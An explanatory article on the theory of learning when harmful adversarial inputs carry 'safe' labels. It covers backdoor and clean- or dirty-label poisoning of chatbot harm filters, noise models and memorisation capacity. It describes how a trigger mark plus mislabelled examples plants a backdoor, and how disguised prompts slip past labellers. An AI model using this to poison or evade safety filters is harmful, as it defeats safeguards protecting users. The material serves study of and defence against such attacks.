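# Learning when harmful adversarial inputs are labelled as safe

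## What it means for harmful inputs to carry safe labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts email into spam and not spam, and the harm filters that companies place in front of chatbots sort users' requests into harmful and safe. Developers usually train such a filter instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect thousands of past messages, give each one a label, which is the class they believe it belongs to, and run a training algorithm that searches for a rule to match the labels. A message together with its label is a training example, and this method is called supervised learning.

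In the simplest form of learning, empirical risk minimisation, the algorithm picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training labels. Developers then measure the test error, the share of messages kept out of training that the rule gets wrong. Training error and test error both compare the rule with labels, which are people's judgements and may be wrong. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, therefore distinguishes a rule's risk, which is its error rate against the truth, from its disagreement rate, which is how often it departs from the labels. The two are equal when the labels are perfect, but when they aren't, a developer can compute only the disagreement rate and has to hope that it tracks the risk.

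That hope fails badly when the wrong labels are all on one kind of harmful input and someone wants that kind to get through.

### Adversarial inputs, marks and backdoors

An adversarial input is one that someone made or chose because they want a model to misjudge it. Much of the research literature uses a narrower sense. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out terminology for the US standards institute NIST, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a model go wrong after deployment. The classic case is a photograph with a few pixels changed. But attackers don't have to start from an innocent original. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) lists guess-and-check among the ways to find such inputs, where an attacker tries many that look likely to fool the model and keeps the ones that do. *Motivating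 the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) doubts that small changes to correctly handled inputs pose a different security problem from other inputs that attackers produce. The broad sense is more useful for a filter, since a spammer has no reason to stay close to an earlier email.

A mark is a feature that someone adds to an input without changing its true class. Papers also call it a trigger, a patch or a watermark. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give the condition exactly. If $h^*$ is the true rule and $\mathrm{patch}(x)$ is the input $x$ with the mark added, then

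$$h^*(\mathrm{patch}(x)) = h^*(x).$$

A fraudulent email is still fraudulent if it contains a mark. The definition requires only that the mark be irrelevant to the right answer, so it may be visible or invisible.

Data poisoning means changing a model's training data to change what it learns. Some poisoning aims to ruin the model, and Vassilev and colleagues note that developers can usually detect this because ordinary measures such as accuracy drop sharply. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a learned rule that makes the model give the wrong answer when a mark is present but leaves its other answers unchanged. In Manoj and Blum's spam example, an attacker adds an unobtrusive mark to typical spam and puts it into the training set under the label "not spam". The model learns to connect the mark with that label, so the attacker can later get most spam through by adding the same mark,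 while the filter works normally for everyone else. The attacker must therefore control both the training data and the messages sent later. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both.

### Ten thousand messages

Suppose a harm filter learns from 10,000 messages. Of these, 5,000 are harmless and labelled "safe", and 4,950 are harmful and labelled "harmful". The remaining 50 are also harmful but are labelled "safe", and each contains a mark that occurs nowhere else in the data.

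The true rule flags every harmful message, marked or not. It disagrees with the labels on the 50 marked messages, so its training error is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. The rule "harmful unless marked" flags harmful messages only when the mark is absent, and it agrees with every label. An algorithm that minimises training errors will therefore never return the true rule if it can also express "harmful unless marked".

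The comparison continues after training:

| | True rule | "Harmful unless marked" |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the 10,000 training labels | 50 | 0 |
| Errors on 2,000 fresh messages without marks | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreements with 2,000 extra messages from the same faulty collection | about 10 | 0 |
| Harmful messages let through, of 100 that carry the mark | 0 | 100 |

The two rules give the same results on ordinary test messages. If the developer sets test messages aside from the same collection, with the same faulty labels, the wrong rule scores better, because the true rule appears to make ten mistakes in 2,000 and the exception appears to make none. The developer can detect the wrong rule only by testing it on marked harmful messages with correct labels. On those, the attack success rate (the share of marked inputs that get the answer the attacker wants) is 100%.

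The example is simplified. A real filter would make many ordinary mistakes on both classes, which if anything makes the exception harder to detect. If a filter already errs on 3% of messages, an extra fraction of a percent will not look suspicious. The exception increases the true error rate by the share of incoming messages that are both harmful and marked. If that share is one in 10,000, the increase is 0.01 percentage points, far below what a routine check would detect. But the sender controls this share, so it can stay at zero through months of testing and then rise as fast as somebody can send messages.

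Adding more ordinary data does not help either. Adding 990,000 unmarked messages with correct labels lowers the true rule's training error from 0.5% to 0.005%, but it still makes 50 errors while the competing rule makes none. Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this for a family of simple models. They show that the attack can succeed with a vanishingly small fraction of corrupted examples, provided that their number is large enough.

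Someone who knows what the mark is will find the exception absurd, but the algorithm doesn't have that information. Some features really do make a suspicious-looking message safe, and if the mark were one of them, the algorithm would receive the same 50 consistent labels. The data alone is therefore not enough to determine which rule is true.

### Wrong labels at random, and wrong labels on one kind of input

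Every large collection contains some wrong labels, and learning algorithms usually work despite them. Whether they do depends on which inputs are mislabelled, so "0.5% noisy" is an incomplete description of the training set above.

Random label noise assigns wrong labels regardless of what the input contains, whereas systematic mislabelling assigns them always or nearly always to one recognisable kind of input. Suppose the same 10,000 messages, including the 50 marked ones, still had 50 wrong labels, but these were scattered at random over all 5,000 harmful messages. One harmful message in a hundred would then be labelled "safe". The marked messages would be mislabelled at the same rate, an average of half a message out of 50, so usually 49 or all 50 of them would be labelled "harmful".

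The true rule still makes 50 training errors. The rule "harmful unless marked" now makes about 99, because it wrongly passes the 49 or 50 marked messages that carry correct labels and disagrees with nearly all of the scattered wrong labels. A very flexible model might still fit the 50 scattered errors by memorizing those messages one by one, but it would learn only a list of unrelated exceptions. The mislabelled messages share no feature that a sender could copy to get a new harmful message through.

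Over the harmful messages as a whole, both training sets have labels that are 99% right. A condition common in the theory of noisy labels catches what this average hides. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) defines two error rates for each input $x$: $\rho_+(x)$, the chance that a positive example receives a negative label, and $\rho_-(x)$, the chance of the reverse. It then requires

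$$\rho_+(x) + \rho_-(x) < 1$$

for every single input, so that a label stays informative about the truth "rather than merely agreeing with it on average". Take "harmful" as the positive class. With scattered errors, $\rho_+$ is 0.01 and $\rho_-$ is 0 everywhere, and the condition holds easily. With the systematic errors, $\rho_+$ is 1 on the marked harmful messages, and there the condition fails.

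Researchers classify label noise by how much it depends on the input. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) describes the usual types. Symmetric noise affects all labels at one fixed rate. Class-conditional noise has a separate rate for each true class. The scattered errors above are of this type, since they affect only harmful messages. Instance-dependent noise can vary from one input to the next. The marked messages are an extreme case, with an error rate of 100% on one small group and zero elsewhere.

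Even milder structure in the label noise can matter. Islam and colleagues degraded images and tables in controlled ways, such as with blur or missing values, and used a pool of classifiers to assign the labels. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, then failed in ways that did not appear when a comparable amount of noise came from fallible raters. The experiment involved no adversary, so it is not direct evidence about marks, but it shows that the noise rate alone is a poor guide to how much harm the noise will do.

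Diochnos distinguishes poisoning, where an adversary with a budget chooses which examples to tamper with, from noise, where chance decides which examples are open to tampering. This is still noise in models where an adversary may then pick the label. Suppose each of the 10,000 messages had a 1% chance of coming under an adversary's control. The adversary would control about 100 messages, but could mislabel all 50 marked messages only if every one of them happened to be in that group. A poisoner with a budget of 50 could choose those 50 directly.

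### Three situations that are easy to confuse

People use "adversarial data" to mean several different things, and a defence that works against one can be useless against another. The filter with 10,000 messages can illustrate each.

Suppose all the training labels are correct, but once the filter is in use, a sender rewords a harmful message until the filter passes it. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of test-time alteration evasion. The sender has exploited a weakness in the filter's rule without changing the training data. If the developers find the message, they can add it to the training set with the label "harmful". Adversarial training does roughly the same thing automatically, using each example's correct label.

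Suppose instead that an attacker contributes 50 harmless messages that carry the mark, and they enter the training set correctly labelled "safe". A person checking the labels would agree with all 50. Yet the filter may learn to treat the mark as a sign of safety and later pass harmful messages that carry it, which is called clean-label poisoning. The true rule and "harmful unless marked" both make no training errors, so the outcome depends on which one the algorithm favours.

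In the original example, the 50 marked messages are harmful and their labels are wrong. When an attacker arranges this, it is called dirty-label poisoning. It breaks the tie between the rules, because the true rule gets those 50 labels wrong. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, report a general belief that clean-label attacks are harder, because the content of each message already fits its label. A model that can predict the label from the content gains little from using the mark. Vassilev and colleagues also say that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples.

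*Checkerboard* (2026) notes that wrong labels tend to make the mark a strong shortcut in training, but the mismatch between content and label may raise suspicion on inspection. Kirci and Gursoy give the example of a tweet full of hate speech labelled "no hate speech". Someone can catch the wrong label if they read the tweet and recognise the hate speech.

### Who assigns the wrong label

An attacker can set the label directly by supplying examples that are already labelled or by changing labels in a stored dataset. The attacker can then choose any mark and any harmful content, since nobody has to find the label convincing.

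An honest labeller can also be deceived into labelling a harmful input as safe, without anyone tampering with the dataset. For example, a harmful request may be disguised as fiction or a classroom exercise, and the person or program that assigns labels takes it as genuine. Like the mark, the disguise leaves the request harmful and appears alongside the label "safe".

The standard terms fit this case badly. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning clean-label when the attacker does not control the labels. In their example, malware detection, anyone can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform, and antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine its label. A malicious file that the signatures miss is falsely labelled "benign". This is a clean-label attack under their definition, but what matters for learning is whether the label is correct, so the file belongs with the 50 mislabelled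 messages.

Data for harm filters also show signs that harmful adversarial prompts are labelled as safe. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) used a set of trained classifiers to find prompts near the border between safe and harmful in WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts with harm labels. Six students then relabelled these prompts without seeing the existing labels. The label changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of the prompts listed in the dataset as adversarial and 7.0% of the others. (The paper's text calls these shares of the prompts first marked safe, but its overall figure, 15.2% of all prompts, fits better if they are shares of every prompt in each group.) Ferrao and colleagues take the gap as a sign that adversarial framing hides harmful intent from automated labellers more than from people.

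These were deliberately hard cases, and the students agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another 12.3% of the prompts were relabelled from harmful to safe. The figures therefore cannot give an error rate for the whole dataset, and they are far from 50 wrong labels out of 50. They suggest that more of the missed harm is among inputs that someone wrote to deceive.

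These errors may also be hard to correct. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) contrasts random human slips, which are probably easy to fix, with errors on examples that people find difficult to classify, which seem harder to fix. A second labeller will usually correct a slip, but if the message was written to fool that kind of labeller, the second may well give the same wrong answer.

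## What a learner can and cannot recover from wrong labels

The 50 marked messages would have the same labels if the mark really made them safe. This limits every learner, however much data or computing power it has.

### Two worlds with the same data

Either the 50 marked messages are harmful and the labellers got them all wrong, or they are safe and the labellers got them all right. The second case could happen if a company's security team tested its staff with imitation phishing emails (fake messages that ask for passwords) and added a tag that only the team can produce. The emails would read like real fraud, and the tag would be the only sign that they are harmless.

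The messages and labels are identical in the two worlds, so an algorithm returns the same rule in both. If the rule passes marked messages, it is wrong in the first world, and if it flags them, it is wrong in the second. Random guessing does not help. If the algorithm flags a marked message with probability $q$, its error rate on marked messages is $1-q$ in the first world and $q$ in the second. These rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

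Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because the extra data would also be the same in both worlds. The developer needs information that differs between them, such as a trusted set, which is a small set of examples whose labels someone has checked independently. The developer could instead assume that no mark can make a message safe, and allow only rules that ignore marks. Empirical risk minimisation would then return the true rule despite its 50 training errors, provided that the remaining rules lack the memorisation capacity, or room for exceptions, to fit the 50 messages by their other content. In the second world, though, the same assumption would make the filter block every imitation phishing email.

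### How often the labels have to be right

Labels that are only sometimes wrong still contain information. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that an input $x$ is harmful, given everything the filter can see. This is often 0 or 1, but can lie in between because two people may send the same words with different intentions. Let $\rho_1(x)$ be the rate at which harmful inputs like $x$ are labelled "safe" ($\rho_+$ earlier), and $\rho_0(x)$ the rate at which safe inputs like $x$ are labelled "harmful" ($\rho_-$ earlier).

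An input can receive the label "harmful" in two ways. Either it is harmful and the labeller gets it right, which has probability $\eta(1-\rho_1)$, or it is safe and the labeller gets it wrong, which has probability $(1-\eta)\rho_0$. Adding these gives

$$P(\text{label "harmful"} \mid x) = \eta(1-\rho_1) + (1-\eta)\rho_0 = (1-\rho_1-\rho_0)\,\eta + \rho_0.$$

A learner can estimate only the left-hand side. For an input that is certainly harmful, $\eta = 1$ and the observed probability is $1-\rho_1$. A majority rule, which flags an input if most labels for its kind are "harmful", is therefore correct only while $\rho_1$ is below one half. Empirical risk minimisation has the same limit when choosing between the true rule and "harmful unless marked", because it picks the rule that agrees with more of the labels on marked messages.

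| Labelling of the 50 marked harmful messages | $\rho_1$ | Expected "harmful" labels | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional slips, as on all other harmful messages | 0.01 | 49.5 | Flags them |
| The disguise fools labellers 4 times in 10 | 0.4 | 30 | Usually flags them |
| The disguise fools labellers 6 times in 10 | 0.6 | 20 | Usually passes them |
| Complete mislabelling | 1 | 0 | Always passes them |

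At an error rate of 0.4, most of the 50 messages will have the wrong label by chance about 6% of the time. With 500 messages, this would happen only a few times in a million. When the error rate is above one half, more data makes the wrong answer more certain.

If both error rates are constant across all inputs, a learner can often do better than a majority rule. When $\rho_1+\rho_0$ is below 1, the observed probability of a "harmful" label rises linearly with $\eta$. If some kinds of input in the data are certainly harmful and others certainly safe, the highest observed probability is $1-\rho_1$ and the lowest is $\rho_0$, so the learner can find both rates and solve for $\eta$. Suppose labellers miss 70% of harmful messages and never flag a safe one. A majority rule would pass every message, but a learner that has worked out the miss rate can flag any kind of message labelled "harmful"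 more than 15% of the time.

This is why random label noise is relatively harmless in theory. *Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1987) gave an efficient algorithm for learning an important class of rules, in which several conditions must all hold and each can be met in up to $k$ ways. The algorithm works whenever the rate of wrong labels is below one half. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025), many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy under such noise, at any fixed rate below one half.

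The correction fails when the error rates vary with the input. Suppose 30% of the labels on one kind of message are "harmful". The messages could all be harmful, with labellers missing 70% of them, or all be safe, with labellers wrongly flagging 30%, or the labels could be perfect and 30% of the messages harmful. The learner can't tell these cases apart from the labels, so it again needs an outside assumption, for example that labellers are right more often than not on every kind of input. Even with that assumption, a majority rule is reliable only in clear cases. If $\eta$ is 0.8, $\rho_1$ is 0.4 and $\rho_0$ is 0, the observed probability is 0.48, so a majority rule classifies this kind of message as safe even though 80% of such messages are harmful.

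Under complete mislabelling, $\rho_1 = 1$ and $\rho_0 = 0$, so the formula gives zero for every value of $\eta$, and no correction can recover the true labels from these ones.

### When only the "harmful" labels are reliable

In practice, "harmful" labels may be more reliable than "safe" ones. Suppose reviewers confirm some harmful messages and everything else is labelled "safe" by default. A message labelled "safe" may then never have been reviewed. Positive-unlabelled learning is a method for this case. It keeps the confirmed harmful messages as positives and treats everything else as an unlabelled mixture of harmful and safe messages.

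With $\rho_0 = 0$, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{label "harmful"} \mid x) = (1-\rho_1)\,\eta,$$

where $1-\rho_1$ is the share of harmful messages that reviewers catch. If that share is the same for every kind of harmful message, the learner can divide by it. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of harmful messages and confirm 3,000 in a set of 10,000. The set then contains about 5,000 harmful messages, of which some 2,000 are in the unlabelled part.

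The method assumes an equal catch rate, but reviewers catch none of the marked messages. A learner that divides zero by 0.6 still gets zero, so it estimates that the marked messages have no chance of being harmful. A learner that allows the catch rate to vary can avoid that conclusion, but it still has no label showing that these messages are harmful.

### When an adversary chooses the errors

The error rates so far have described labellers. Another branch of theory studies how much damage an adversary can do by corrupting a limited share $\beta$ of the training data.

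Leslie Valiant proposed the first such model, malicious noise, in 1985. Each time the learner asks for an example, there is a probability $\beta$ that an adversary supplies it instead. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution of the data and the state of the learner. It may choose any input and any label, but it cannot choose which examples to replace.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ in each class unless

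$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The proof adds frequencies to the two-world argument. Suppose that in the first world, messages of kind $u$ are harmful and make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the harmful class, while messages of kind $w$ are safe and make up the same share of the safe class. In the second world, $u$ and $w$ swap roles. When the learner asks for a harmful example in the first world, it gets a genuine $u$ with probability $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$ and a false $w$ from the adversary with probability $\beta$. In the second world, it gets a genuine $w$ with probability $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$ and a false $u$ with probability $\beta$. The adversary does the same with requests for safe examples. The two worlds look identical to the learner when $\beta = (1-\beta)\varepsilon$, which rearranges to the bound. Whatever rule the learner picks for $u$ and $w$, its error reaches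 $\varepsilon$ in one of the worlds.

The adversary needs only as many false examples of a kind as there are genuine ones. For an error of at most 10%, the corrupted share must be below 9.1%. The theorem holds for any amount of data and computation. It assumes that the learner has to work for every distribution of inputs, and that the class of rules contains two that disagree in the way described, as almost any useful class does. Kearns and Li showed that a small corrupted share does guarantee a small average error. If $\beta$ is under $\varepsilon/4$, a rule that nearly minimises disagreements with a large enough sample has an error below $\varepsilon$.

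They also found that a learner tolerates much less error if it sees examples from only one class. For rules that require a set of yes-or-no features to hold together, the limit on $\beta$ drops below $\varepsilon/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of available features. With 101 features and a target error of 10%, the limit is below 0.1% instead of 9.1%. Positive-unlabelled learning is different because its unlabelled mixture still contains both classes.

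*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced a stronger adversary, which sees the whole clean training set before choosing which examples to corrupt. Like the poisoner with a budget of 50 described earlier, it could relabel exactly the 50 marked messages. A malicious adversary with the same 0.5% share would replace about 50 randomly selected messages. It could replace them with mislabelled marked messages, but nearly all the correctly labelled marked messages would remain, so about half of the marked messages would have the wrong label.

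*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) works out the lowest error a learner can guarantee in these models. That error depends on whether the learned rule must always give the same answer to the same input or may randomise.

| What the adversary may do | Best fixed rule | Best randomised rule | With $\beta$ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a random share $\beta$ of examples (malicious) | $\beta/(1-\beta)$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta/(1-\beta)$ | 0.50% and 0.25% |
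| Choose a share $\beta$ and change anything (nasty) | $2\beta$ | $1.5\beta$ | 1% and 0.75% |
| Choose a share $\beta$ and change only labels | $2\beta$ | $\beta$ | 1% and 0.5% |

These are limits that a learner approaches as its data grows. The factor of 2 arises when an input appears with frequency $2\beta$ and the adversary corrupts half of its labels, so that they split evenly whichever label is true. A fixed rule must pick one label and may be wrong every time, giving an error rate of $2\beta$, but a coin toss is wrong half the time, giving an error rate of $\beta$. For nasty noise, Blanc shows that the randomised limit also falls to $\beta$ if the learner knows how the inputs are distributed, which it can learn from a large enough sample of uncorrupted, unlabelled inputs.

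The extra power of the nasty adversary may matter more when computing time is limited. Blanc and colleagues found that, for learners that must handle every distribution, any class that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, with a somewhat larger error. If the distribution is fixed in advance, the gap between the two kinds of noise can be arbitrarily large, assuming a standard cryptographic conjecture. Their example relies on contradictory pairs, where the same input appears with both labels. A learner that finds such a pair knows that the adversary supplied at least one of the two, which reveals something about the adversary's behaviour. The learner gets no such clue from the 50 marked messages, because their labels all agree.

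### A small average error can hide a total failure

All these results limit the filter's average error over the inputs it receives. If that average is at most $\varepsilon$ and one kind of input makes up a share $p$ of the total, the error on that kind can be as high as $\varepsilon/p$, or 100% if $p$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$.

Suppose harmful messages with the mark make up 0.5% of both the training set and incoming mail. The rule "harmful unless marked" then has an average error of 0.5%, which is within the 1% that the best fixed rule can guarantee against a nasty adversary and equals the best randomised guarantee against an adversary that changes only labels. A learner can therefore be optimal in average error and still let every marked message through.

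A developer could ask for a stricter guarantee, such as that at most a tenth of marked messages get through. Marked messages make up 1% of the harmful class, so the error in that class would have to be at most 0.1%. By Kearns and Li's bound, the adversary must then control less than 0.1% of the training data, which is fewer than ten messages in 10,000, but the example has 50.

Even this approach fails if the mark never occurs in ordinary mail. Kearns and Li noted that a learner can in effect ignore very unlikely examples because they add negligible error. That is reasonable in their model, which measures error on the distribution that produced the genuine training examples, but an attacker's later messages need not follow that distribution.

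### Attacks on one chosen input

More recent work replaces the average with a stricter measure, the share of inputs that an attacker could make the learner get wrong through instance-targeted poisoning. In this attack, the attacker knows which input the learner will face and alters the training data so that the learner gets it wrong. The attacker may prepare a different training set for each target, so a share of 90% does not mean that one poisoned dataset causes a 90% error rate. In a backdoor attack, one poisoned dataset has to work for every marked input.

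Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, studied an attacker who can add any number of correctly labelled training examples but cannot change the existing ones. They assumed that some rule in the learner's class labels every input correctly. If the learner makes no training errors, the added examples cannot raise its overall error much, but they can make it misclassify an input the attacker has chosen. They call the share of inputs vulnerable to this the attackable rate.

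In one of their examples, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each rule flags a single interval. The true rule flags nothing, and the learner returns the longest interval that contains no example labelled "safe". To make it flag a target number, the attacker adds correctly labelled safe examples everywhere else until the gap around the target is the longest one left. Every number outside the training set is open to this attack, so the attackable rate is 100%. A learner that returns the shortest interval consistent with the data is almost immune. Both learners fit the training data perfectly, so the difference in vulnerability comes entirely from how they choose among rules that fit.

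Blum and colleagues proved that no learner can robustly learn linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, in this sense when there are two or more features. Their proof constructs two cases that the learner cannot tell apart, using only correct labels. In a three-feature version, all the genuine examples lie on a circle and have the same label. The attacker adds equally many examples with the opposite label on a second circle that touches the first at the target. Either circle could be the genuine one, and the target's label depends on which it is, so any learner is wrong half the time. A guaranteed gap between examples with different labels makes robust learning possible, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

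Limiting the attacker to $t$ added examples helps much more. The learner then needs roughly $dt/\varepsilon$ examples to reach an attackable rate of $\varepsilon$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. The learner splits the data into $10t+1$ blocks, trains a rule on each and takes a majority vote, and the attacker can affect at most $t$ of the blocks.

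An attacker who can also replace genuine examples, both inputs and labels, is harder to resist. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, again assumed that the class contains a perfect rule. They proved that any class learnable without an attack stays learnable if the corrupted share shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. If the attacker cannot predict the learner's random choices, it is enough to train on a small random sample. With 1,000 corrupted examples in a million, this method trains on about 32 examples and has at most a 3.2% chance of including a corrupted one. An attacker who knows the random choices can defeat this method, so the learner must instead take a vote among rules trained on separate parts of the data.

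But if the corrupted share stays constant, however small, an attacker can push a linear classifier's targeted error towards 100% on some distributions just by changing labels, as Gao and colleagues showed. In their construction, harmful inputs lie on one circle and safe inputs on another directly below it. The attacker reverses the labels on a short arc around the target and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted boundary then fits all the labels but misclassifies the target. Like the labels on marked messages, the wrong labels are consistent within a small region, so a learner that fits its data well will follow them. In experiments on real data, Gao and colleagues also found that more accurate methods, such as convolutional neural networks, tended to be more vulnerable, and that two common ways of discouraging overfitting did not help.

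A result in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) seems at first to contradict this. Their attacker may also replace a constant share $\beta$ of the examples, and their class also contains a perfect rule. They proved that the best achievable targeted error is proportional to $\beta d$, which is small for a simple class and a small $\beta$. Their learner splits the data into about $7\beta n$ groups, where $n$ is the number of examples, and takes a vote among rules trained on the groups.

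The two results are consistent because Gao and colleagues' theorem covers only learners that, without an attack, would reach any desired accuracy given enough data. The voting learner does not meet that condition. Its groups contain about $1/(7\beta)$ examples each however large the training set becomes, so most groups contain no example of a pattern as rare as the attacker's. With 10,000 messages and a $\beta$ of 0.5%, there are 350 groups of about 29 messages. The 50 marked messages fall in at most 50 groups, so at least 300 groups produce rules from data without the mark. If those rules recognise harmful content, the filter flags marked messages correctly. It would also flag the security team's imitation phishing emails, since 50 genuine exceptions would be outvoted in the same way.

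The vote also produces a certificate for each input, which is a number of training examples that an attacker could replace without changing the answer. If 300 rules vote "harmful" and 50 vote "safe", the certificate is one less than half the difference, or 124. The filter would therefore have given the same answer if someone had corrected all 50 marked messages before training. The answer can still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that it is stable.

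The guarantee is weak for realistic filters. Rules trained on 29 messages are unlikely to be good, and at a $\beta$ of 0.5% the product $\beta d$ reaches 100% once the VC dimension $d$ is 200, which large neural networks far exceed. Real classes of rules also rarely contain a perfect one. If the best rule in the class has an error of OPT, Hanneke and colleagues can guarantee an error of at most a constant multiple of OPT plus a term proportional to $\beta d$. They also proved that no deterministic learner can bring that multiple below 2 on every distribution.

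## How a model learns the exception and keeps its accuracy

A learner can return the rule "harmful unless marked" only if that rule is in its class, the set of rules it can express. The rule must also classify ordinary messages correctly, or the developer will notice a drop in accuracy. Manoj and Blum define a class's memorisation capacity as a measure of how much room it has for such exceptions. In their setting, this capacity determines whether a backdoor attack can succeed.

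### Room for exceptions

Manoj and Blum assume that the learner uses empirical risk minimisation and that its hypothesis class contains a true rule $h^*$, which labels every ordinary input correctly. The attacker chooses a mark, adds it to randomly selected inputs from one class, gives them the other class's label and puts them into the clean training set. The attack succeeds if, however much clean data the learner has, some rule in the hypothesis class fits every training example, clean or marked, and the rule the learner returns mislabels nearly all new marked inputs.

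Memorisation capacity is the number of groups of unusual inputs that the class can label at will. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of ordinary inputs. The class can memorise $k$ separate groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$ if, for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, it contains a rule $\hat h$ with

$$\hat h(x)=b_i \ \text{ for all } x\in X_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\right]=1.$$

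The capacity is the largest such $k$. The second condition requires that the exceptions not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. This is possible only if ordinary inputs practically never fall in the groups, because for each group, some of the rules give the wrong label.

In a backdoor attack on a harm filter, the relevant group is the marked versions of all harmful messages. If the class of rules can memorise this group, it contains one rule that flags these messages and another that passes them, and no amount of ordinary data can distinguish the two rules.

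The capacity of the class is at most its VC dimension. If the class can memorise $k$ groups, it can label one input from each group in all $2^k$ ways, so its VC dimension is at least $k$. The capacity may be much lower, since it counts only the labellings that leave the labels of ordinary inputs unchanged. A class with a single rule has a capacity of zero. But if every ordinary input is the same point, linear rules with $d$ features can have a capacity of $d$, which is their full VC dimension when the boundary must pass through the origin.

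Manoj and Blum prove that an attack exists whenever the capacity for marked groups is at least 1. Up to a constant factor, the number of marked examples that suffices is

$$m \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}}\left(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the class, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the share of marked inputs on which the attack may fail, and $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails. An attacker who wants a success rate of 99% instead of 90% needs ten times as many examples under this formula. The amount of clean data does not appear in it.

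The proof treats training as two learning problems solved by one rule. By standard statistical arguments, a rule that fits enough clean examples will be accurate on new ordinary inputs, and a rule that fits enough marked examples with wrong labels will give the wrong label to most new marked inputs. Each guarantee depends only on its own set of examples. If the capacity is $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ backdoors with different marks at once.

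They also prove that no attack can succeed if the capacity is zero. Suppose one did. If ordinary inputs sometimes fall in the marked group, mislabelling that group causes errors on ordinary inputs, and enough clean data would rule it out. If they never do, the class contains a rule that mislabels the group and labels every ordinary input correctly, so the capacity is at least 1, which contradicts the assumption. The theorem does not exclude a cruder attack that also raises the error rate on ordinary inputs.

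### A direction that ordinary data do not use

A worked example needs only two features. Let $x_1$ describe the content of a message, with positive values for harmful content, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the message has the mark and 0 if it doesn't. Without the mark, a harmful message is at $(1,0)$ and a safe one is at $(-1,0)$. Adding the mark moves the harmful message to $(1,1)$, where it is labelled "safe".

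| Message | Position | Training label | True rule: harmful if $x_1>0$ | Learned rule: harmful if $x_1-2x_2>0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no mark | (1, 0) | Harmful | 1, harmful | 1, harmful |
| Safe, no mark | (−1, 0) | Safe | −1, safe | −1, safe |
| Harmful, marked | (1, 1) | Safe | 1, harmful | −1, safe |

The learned rule fits all three points, while the true rule gets the third label wrong. All ordinary messages lie on the line $x_2=0$, where the two rules agree because the term $-2x_2$ is zero.

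The weight of −2 follows from a general construction in Manoj and Blum's proof. Let $R$ be the largest score, in absolute value, that the true rule gives to a clean training example. The construction gives a feature unused in ordinary data a weight of $2R$ divided by the size of the mark, with the sign that favours the attacker's label. In the example, $R$ and the size of the mark are both 1. If the most blatant harmful message were at $(3,0)$, the weight would be −6, which is enough to outweigh the content of any message in the training set.

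A linear model is overparameterised in this sense if it has $d$ features but ordinary data vary in only $s<d$ independent directions. Its memorisation capacity is then at least $d-s$, which is 1 in the example. With 1,000 features and data that vary in 800 directions, an attacker could plant at least 200 independent backdoors.

The attacker may not need to know which directions ordinary data leave unused. On average, only a fraction $s/d$ of a random direction's squared length lies in the directions that ordinary data use. If $s$ is 10 and $d$ is 10,000, this fraction is 0.1%, so a random mark of length 1 moves a message by about 0.03 in those directions. Manoj and Blum prove that a random mark works with high probability once $d$ is large enough compared with $s$ and with the gap between ordinary data and the true boundary.

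The result changes when ordinary data fill the space. Suppose ordinary messages are spread evenly over the square with corners at $(\pm1,\pm1)$, and the true rule is still $x_1>0$. The rule $x_1-2x_2>0$ is now wrong on 37.5% of them. Any straight boundary through the centre that puts $(1,1)$ on the safe side is wrong on at least 25%, so a model limited to such boundaries can no longer learn the exception without losing accuracy on ordinary messages.

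Manoj and Blum prove this for any number of features. Their data lie in a convex region, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and every small ball inside the region has some probability of containing an ordinary input. If the rules are linear with boundaries through the origin, the capacity is zero, because any two different boundaries have a wedge between them that contains ordinary inputs. Only the data differ from the case where the data lie on a line, so the class of rules and its VC dimension are the same in both cases.

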